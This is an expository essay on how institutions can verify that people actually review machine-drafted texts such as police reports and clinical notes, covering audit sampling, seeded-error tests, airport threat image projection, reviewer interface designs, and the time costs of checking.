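Keystroke logs are limited evidence of review because reading produces no keystrokes. The programmers who caught hidden defects spent most of their time not typing. Logs may be more useful for showing how a passage was written. Duolingo's online English test uses software that measures how long test takers hold each key and pause between keys, to tell composing from copying. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, estimate that it wrongly flags about 1% of those who aren't copying. An institution could perhaps use similar software to see whether an editor composed a passage or copied it from elsewhere.

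California requires police departments to keep the first draft of a machine-generated report. The draft shows which sentences the software wrote but not whether the officer checked them. Axon now lets departments keep drafts, but the setting is off by default and saves only the unedited version. An auditor who has both the draft and the source record can find the draft's errors and count how many the officer corrected.

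### Comparing a sample with the source record

The most direct way to check whether signed texts are accurate is to compare them with recordings. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) tells organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerated error rate, and to log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why. The sample should be random, because editors who know which texts auditors will examine can take more care over those.

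Such a sample has to be large if errors are rare. If a share q of signed notes contains a serious error, the chance of drawing k notes without one is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that q is below 1%, auditors need to check 299 notes and find no serious errors. Lijo approximates the required number as 3 divided by the error rate, so showing that q is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 notes. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, the smaller audit takes about 100 hours and the larger about 1,000. Even a perfect result doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the notes, because the drafts may have been good to begin with.

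Software could make the comparisons more cheaply, but it tends to miss omissions in other texts as well as in clinical notes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians who edited faulty replies to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This small study gives some reason to have people look for omissions even where software checks the rest.

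### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error, one planted in a draft on purpose, is the only sign of review that directly tests whether an editor would have changed a wrong draft. A hospital might take a correct draft, alter a dose or delete a symptom, and put it among a doctor's other drafts. After the doctor signs, the hospital holds the note back and records whether she restored the right information. The estimated detection rate is the number of seeded errors she corrected divided by the number she received.

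The table gives the range of true rates that would be compatible with a measured rate of 70%, at 95% confidence.

| Errors seeded | Errors corrected | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

A hospital can get a usable estimate from 100 errors but learns very little from ten. If it spreads 100 errors over ten doctors, it learns something about the team but almost nothing about any one doctor. To get separate rates for doses, omissions and misplaced urgency, it needs about 100 errors of each kind.

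The rate can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the doctors correct 70% of the seeded errors and, in the same batch, 35 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 50 of them, and about 15 are still in the notes. If real errors are harder to find, as they may well be, more than 15 remain.

Belzak and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the people who review Duolingo's exam recordings. They attached fake cheating alerts to 170 sessions and mixed these sessions into the reviewers' normal work without telling the reviewers. Duolingo had already certified these test takers' scores, so a wrong decision couldn't harm anyone. The reviewers rejected 50% of the fake alerts. After Duolingo told them not to uphold an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour, they rejected 71% of a second set. They also rejected more genuine alerts, 13% instead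 of 9%, and some of the rejected alerts may have been right. An institution should therefore count the correct passages that its editors spoil as well as the errors they fix.

In the first round, reviewers rejected 68% of the fake alerts about Western test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers, a difference hidden by the average. The groups were small, but the gap is worrying, and a signature or time log would not have revealed it.

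### The squirrels in Axon's drafts

Axon offers seeded errors. If a department turns on the setting, Draft One inserts sentences such as "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." The officer must remove these sentences before copying or submitting the text.

Planting absurd sentences about squirrels in a draft police report is a reasonable way to make officers look at the page, but a poor measure of whether they detect errors. Officers must remove every squirrel before they can submit the report, so the final success rate is always 100%. The number of failed attempts would be a better measure, but the log entries that Axon describes don't include it. An officer could also find such absurd sentences by skimming, and still miss a "yeah" that the draft had turned into an admission.

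Few departments seem to want the deliberate-error feature. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". That remark is now at least two years old, and nobody appears to have published a count of the departments that have turned the feature on. EFF obtained the settings of one department, in Campbell, California, and describes three options as selected, none of which is this feature.

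The reluctance is understandable, because officers who want to finish a report may resent hunting for planted sentences about squirrels, and some may take the test as an insult. A more realistic error would be more informative but more dangerous, since a false threat or a wrong dose could do harm if it reached a court or a patient. Axon prevents this by blocking submission, and Duolingo prevented it by using finished cases. A hospital can't easily use finished cases, because a doctor would probably recognise a patient she had already written up. It would have to hold back every seeded note until somebody had restored the correct text, which would delay real work.

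### What airports have learned

Airports have tested their staff with planted errors for more than twenty years. Their X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of a few percent of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it was a test.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. If a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests, and ideally more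 than 0.9, which took an average of 481. More tests were needed as scores approached the maximum, because screeners who find nearly everything are hard to tell apart.

Few editors handle enough texts to be judged individually this way. If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and 3% contain a seeded error, she will have seen 100 seeded errors after about 167 working days and 481 after more than three years. A hospital can sensibly compare teams or types of error within weeks, but it should be slow to judge individual doctors.

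The airport's scores predicted performance on real threats. In nearly 1,200 covert attempts to smuggle prohibited items through, screeners with higher scores caught more of the items. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. A seeded test may therefore rank editors correctly but overstate the share of real errors they catch.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to have a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons, and editors could similarly learn what planted errors look like. A hospital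 can reduce this risk by planting mistakes that its software has actually made, including those found only by an audit, since the ones doctors noticed are easier to catch.

Tests have also caused disruption. In 2002, a screener in Los Angeles mistook a projected gun for a real one, and officials partly evacuated two terminals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed*. In Atlanta in 2006, officials closed the checkpoints for two hours after the machine failed to identify a test image as a test, according to AviationPros. A seeded error in a text could cause similar alarm if a doctor phones a patient about an invented result.

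### Who sees the results?

The vendor needs to know which kinds of error its software makes and which ones editors miss, but it doesn't need the editors' names. It may already know more than its customers. EFF found that Axon was tracking which police reports had used Draft One before it offered usage reports to customers, at a time when a Colorado department couldn't list its own.

An employer needs detection rates by team and type of error, along with workloads to see whether people had time to check. The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that airports weren't submitting all their projected-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, so the security agency couldn't make full use of them to improve training.

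A court has to judge one text, so averages are of limited use to it. Even if a department's officers catch 90% of the errors planted to test them, a defendant doesn't know whether this officer caught the error in this report. To find out, the defence needs the recording, the first draft, the signed version and the log of what the officer opened.

The public can't inspect most of these texts. California, for example, exempts police narratives from disclosure, and patients' notes are private everywhere. Outsiders therefore depend on institutions to publish their overall error and detection rates and how they measured them. Airport security agencies have a reason to refuse, since smugglers could exploit the figures, and the public version of GAO's *Aviation Security* omits the results of covert tests. Hospitals seem to have no comparable reason to hide how many wrong doses their doctors catch.

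## What makes editing a stronger check, and what does it cost?

If a hospital finds that its doctors miss half the wrong doses in machine-drafted notes, it has to change how they edit. Telling them that a machine wrote the draft is easy but has had mixed results. Other changes make errors easier to find or make editors look harder for them, and most use some of the time the drafts were meant to save.

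### Linking each sentence to its source

Checking a draft is tedious because the editor has to find the right minute of a recording or the right page of a file for each claim. Software can help by linking every sentence to the passage that supports it. It can also list passages the draft doesn't use, which helps the editor find omissions.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested both features on 26 NASA researchers and engineers. Each participant edited two machine-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars, one with ordinary citations and the other with a tool that matched the draft's claims to claims in the source papers. Participants trusted the language model less with the tool (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22 with ordinary citations), but they edited no more. On a similarity scale where 1 means no changes to the draft, the final texts scored 0.75 with the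 tool and 0.73 without it.

These scores can't show whether participants changed the right sentences, so the links may have helped in ways the study didn't measure. The tool was also new to participants, and they had only about 20 minutes per task. Still, the study suggests that making editors more suspicious doesn't by itself make them act on their suspicions. The results may even overstate how well the tool works, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded people who had rushed through both tasks without using the features, and those are the editors who most need help in a workplace.

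### Deciding before reading the draft

An editor could resist anchoring by writing down his own answer before reading the draft. The eye surgeon might have spent ten seconds noting "two weeks; ask about pain and sight" before he saw the drafted reply. Comparing the two would then have shown him that the draft left out those questions.

The autocomplete experiments suggest that the order matters. After accounting for text that writers had accepted directly, Bhat and colleagues still found that the assistant influenced which topics writers chose.

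*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of judging first. In it, 214 people worked on writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Participants preferred questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed, but these worked less well. An institution therefore shouldn't choose between such designs based on which ones editors like.

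But these participants assessed the machine's plan without writing down a judgement of their own. Röttger's participants wrote their own paragraphs first, and many still approved a machine's version that misrepresented them. A prior judgement probably protects editors only if they go back to it. Software could encourage this by showing their notes beside the draft.

### Comments instead of a draft

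A more radical option is for the person to write the whole text and use the software only for comments. The writer then decides what goes into the text and can accept or ignore each proposed change.

In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 people revised student essays of average quality, with eight minutes for each. They used either a chatbot or software that attached comments to particular passages. When the task was to improve grammar and style, people with the chatbot pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the essay, compared with 35 words and 6.8% when they used the comments. They also felt more in control with the comments, and agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (4.0 out of 5, against 2.3 with the chatbot). When the task was to improve structure and argument, the share of the essay they changed did not differ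 reliably between the two tools.

Comments therefore preserved more of the human text. The experiment didn't measure how many errors participants caught, and both groups started from a human's essay, so it can't show that comments lead to more accurate texts than post-editing. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of actual control, because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control while adopting the machine's ideas.

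### Marking doubtful passages

Software can estimate which words in a draft are most likely to be wrong and highlight them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 24 professional translators, who edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Eighteen saw highlights and six did not. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without.

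Most of the translators didn't think the highlights helped, and several called them a distraction. The comparison group was also small, with six people. But the texts were realistic and the editors were professionals, which makes this one of the better tests of any improvement.

Highlighting can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions using AI answers, half of which were wrong. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a level of uncertainty for each step of the AI's reasoning made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. No type of marking reliably improved their accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that the translators had the original text beside the draft and could check whatever was highlighted at once, while the people answering medical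 questions had to follow links or search the web.

*SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty within a text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the parts without highlights. But methods that look for inconsistency give their lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that a model repeats every time, so those claims can go unmarked. Omissions can't be highlighted either, because there is no text to mark. A ranked list of things to inspect may work better than colour alone. In an 18-person study reported in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such a list, with context and possible responses for each item, made checking more efficient and less tiring than confidence cues did.

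### Asking for a reason

An editor who must explain why she is accepting a change has to think about it, at least briefly. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who had to justify each choice accepted 41%.

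The second group accepted sound suggestions no less often than the first (86% against 81%), so its students weren't just rejecting more of everything. But students who gave reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial.

Students also had to justify rejections. If a hospital required reasons only for overriding the software, accepting its output would be the easier choice. Even a rule that required reasons for both choices might become less effective over time. A doctor who has to justify her decisions on 20 notes a day could soon be typing "checked" every time, and an experiment in a single class can't rule that out.

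### A second reader, or fewer texts

The best evidence from ordinary work supports using a second human reader. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, physicians removed about half of the serious errors that transcriptionists had left, or about one for every 11 notes. But the median note waited more than 23 hours between its return from the transcriptionist and the physician's signature. That delay is often acceptable for a discharge summary, but not for a reply to a patient with a possible eye infection.

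Limiting how many texts each person reviews would protect the time that every other improvement needs. Regulators recommend such limits, but trials of them are hard to find, so the case for them rests mostly on calculations of how long editing takes. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. At that rate, a doctor would need an hour and a half to edit 20 notes and could edit only ten in 45 minutes.

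In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang, information management researchers in Wellington, describe what happens without a limit. Their article draws on an industry panel, so its figures are impressions, not measurements. They report that someone with little expertise can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. A document's creator once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but those shares have roughly reversed. Some reviewers can't keep up and let documents through.

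Capping each reviewer's load wouldn't solve this on its own. If colleagues keep producing reports at the same rate, the queue will grow until the organisation hires more reviewers, accepts fewer reports or quietly drops the cap.

### Can software check the draft?

Software doesn't get tired, so it seems well suited to checking many drafts. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes an encouraging 2025 test of a language model trained to find errors in chest X-ray reports, such as "left" for "right" or a missing "no". Researchers ran it and GPT-4 on 55,339 hospital reports, and both models flagged the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

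A radiologist using this system would have to recheck about one report in 91, and would find a real error in between half and four fifths of those. That is little extra work for catching a report that names the wrong lung. But the radiologists examined only flagged reports, so the test doesn't show how many errors the models missed. The reports also weren't AI drafts, and newer models may well do better.

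AI checkers are weak at detecting omissions, as the tests on clinic notes showed. Even the checker used by Fox and colleagues' firm scored 0.89 for added or altered content but only 0.52, little better than chance, for omissions. Switching to another developer's model did not remove the gap. Fox and colleagues think this is because "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. They also tested two methods that first list the transcript's facts. The better one caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a summary cited an examination finding that was missing from the examination section.

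### Who is in control if a model chooses what to check?

Suppose a clinic runs that method on 1,000 drafted notes, 150 of which have an important omission. It would flag about 55 of those, along with about 53 complete notes. A doctor who reads only the 108 flagged notes could correct every omission in them, but about 95 incomplete notes would still go into patients' records without her review. The real figures would differ, because Fox and colleagues found that settings chosen on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial products.

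Whoever writes the checker's instructions also has a lot of influence. When Fox and colleagues tried the more lenient standard on scribes' notes, the share of proposed errors that the checking model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the vendor sets that standard, it decides which problems the doctor hears about.

No editor checks everything. Without software that flags possible errors, a doctor editing machine-generated notes would choose what to verify by habit, or by how much energy she had late in the day, and she might choose worse than the software. The software strengthens her control if she reads the notes as carefully as before and also gets its warnings, but weakens it if she stops reading whatever it doesn't flag. A clinic can guard against this by giving her some unflagged notes at random and counting the errors she finds.

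### The time that drafting saves

Setting the costs of these improvements beside the gains shows how few of them are free.

| Change | Gain | Cost | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking claims to sources (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | More caution, but no more editing | Lower usability | Online experiment |
| Questions before the draft (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less overreliance | Time to answer | Controlled experiment |
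| Comments instead of rewrites (Lou and colleagues) | Smaller edits, more felt control | Mental demand of 81 out of 100, against 52 | Laboratory |
| Highlights (Sarti and colleagues) | More planted errors corrected | Distraction, with no general gain in speed | Professionals on test texts |
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted | A reason for each decision | University course |
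| Second reader (Zhou and colleagues) | About half the remaining serious errors removed | Another person's time, and delay | Real hospital notes |

The drafts often save too little time to make up for these drawbacks. At NYU's hospitals, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they used a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a saving of about 7%. NYU adds that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset this saving. Clinicians used about one draft in five. If a clinician reads five drafts and uses one, she saves 24 seconds, but she loses them if she spends six seconds on each of the other four. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received a reply.

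Other studies of drafted replies are no more consistent. Guo and colleagues found that measured time savings varied, though many clinicians felt less burdened. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the median time physicians spent reading a message rose from 26 to 31 seconds after they began receiving drafts, and barely changed among physicians who never received them. But it also rose, from 25 to 29 seconds, in a group that seems not to have started receiving drafts yet, so the drafts may explain only part of the increase.

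Summaries of patients' records have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot that found no clear drop in mental load, apparently in part because clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians saved no significant time on a chart-review exercise, yet 87.5% expected the tool to make them faster. Police officers in the randomised trial of drafted reports similarly overestimated the time they saved.

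Faster software would not fully resolve the conflict. Someone who writes a letter from a patient's file has to consult the file, so much of the checking happens during the writing. A doctor who is given a draft can finish the letter without opening the file. Suppose a discharge letter takes 12 minutes to write, most of them spent looking things up. Reading a draft takes her two minutes, and comparing it with the file takes another six. The draft therefore saves ten minutes if she skips the comparison and four if she makes it. A hospital that fills all ten minutes with extra patients leaves her no time to check.

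Drafting is still useful because it saves four minutes on every letter. But the hospital should measure the saving with checking time included before it decides how to use it.

### Will future editors know how to write?

Doctors can tell which question is missing from a reply partly because they have written hundreds of replies. Trainees who only ever edit may not learn this. Tate and Yang describe how an organisation could run out of experts. It hires fewer juniors, its overloaded reviewers leave, and less experienced colleagues who trust the software more replace them.

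The existing evidence for this is indirect. A good test would randomly assign trainees to write or edit for a year and then compare how many planted errors each group caught. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) instead describes a study that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays and found weaker neural connectivity in those who relied on a language model. That suggests they were thinking less hard at the time, as one would expect, but it doesn't show that they later wrote or edited any worse.

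The fear could also be exaggerated. A trainee who edits sees many more examples than one who writes, and could learn a lot by comparing each draft with the record. Having trainees write some of their texts unaided is still a sensible precaution. This takes some time, but the hospital can also use those texts to measure how many errors people make without drafts, which it needs to know to judge whether the drafts help.

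### Texts that a machine should not draft

For some texts, none of these improvements is enough. The clearest example is a witness's account. The witness has to check the draft against their own memory, which nobody else can consult and which reading the draft can alter. An expert's opinion, a peer review and a housing officer's reasons for refusing an application raise a related problem. Readers want to know what the expert, reviewer or officer concluded, and a draft can supply a conclusion before that person has reached one.

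The argument against a restriction is that witnesses have rarely written their statements alone. Police officers often interview a witness, write the statement and ask the witness to sign it. The witness is already editing a draft by someone who may have a theory of the case. Software working from a recording of the interview might stay closer to what the witness said. A ban would also be hardest on people who write poorly or in a second language, and nobody could enforce it against a witness using a chatbot at home.

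This is a good argument against banning all help, but a weaker one against requiring people to give their account before they see a draft. A witness could first give the account aloud, in their own words, and software could then write it up, provided that the police keep the recording and disclose it. A defence lawyer who doubted a detail in the draft could check it against the recording. A police officer could do the same by dictating what he saw before he opens the draft of his report.
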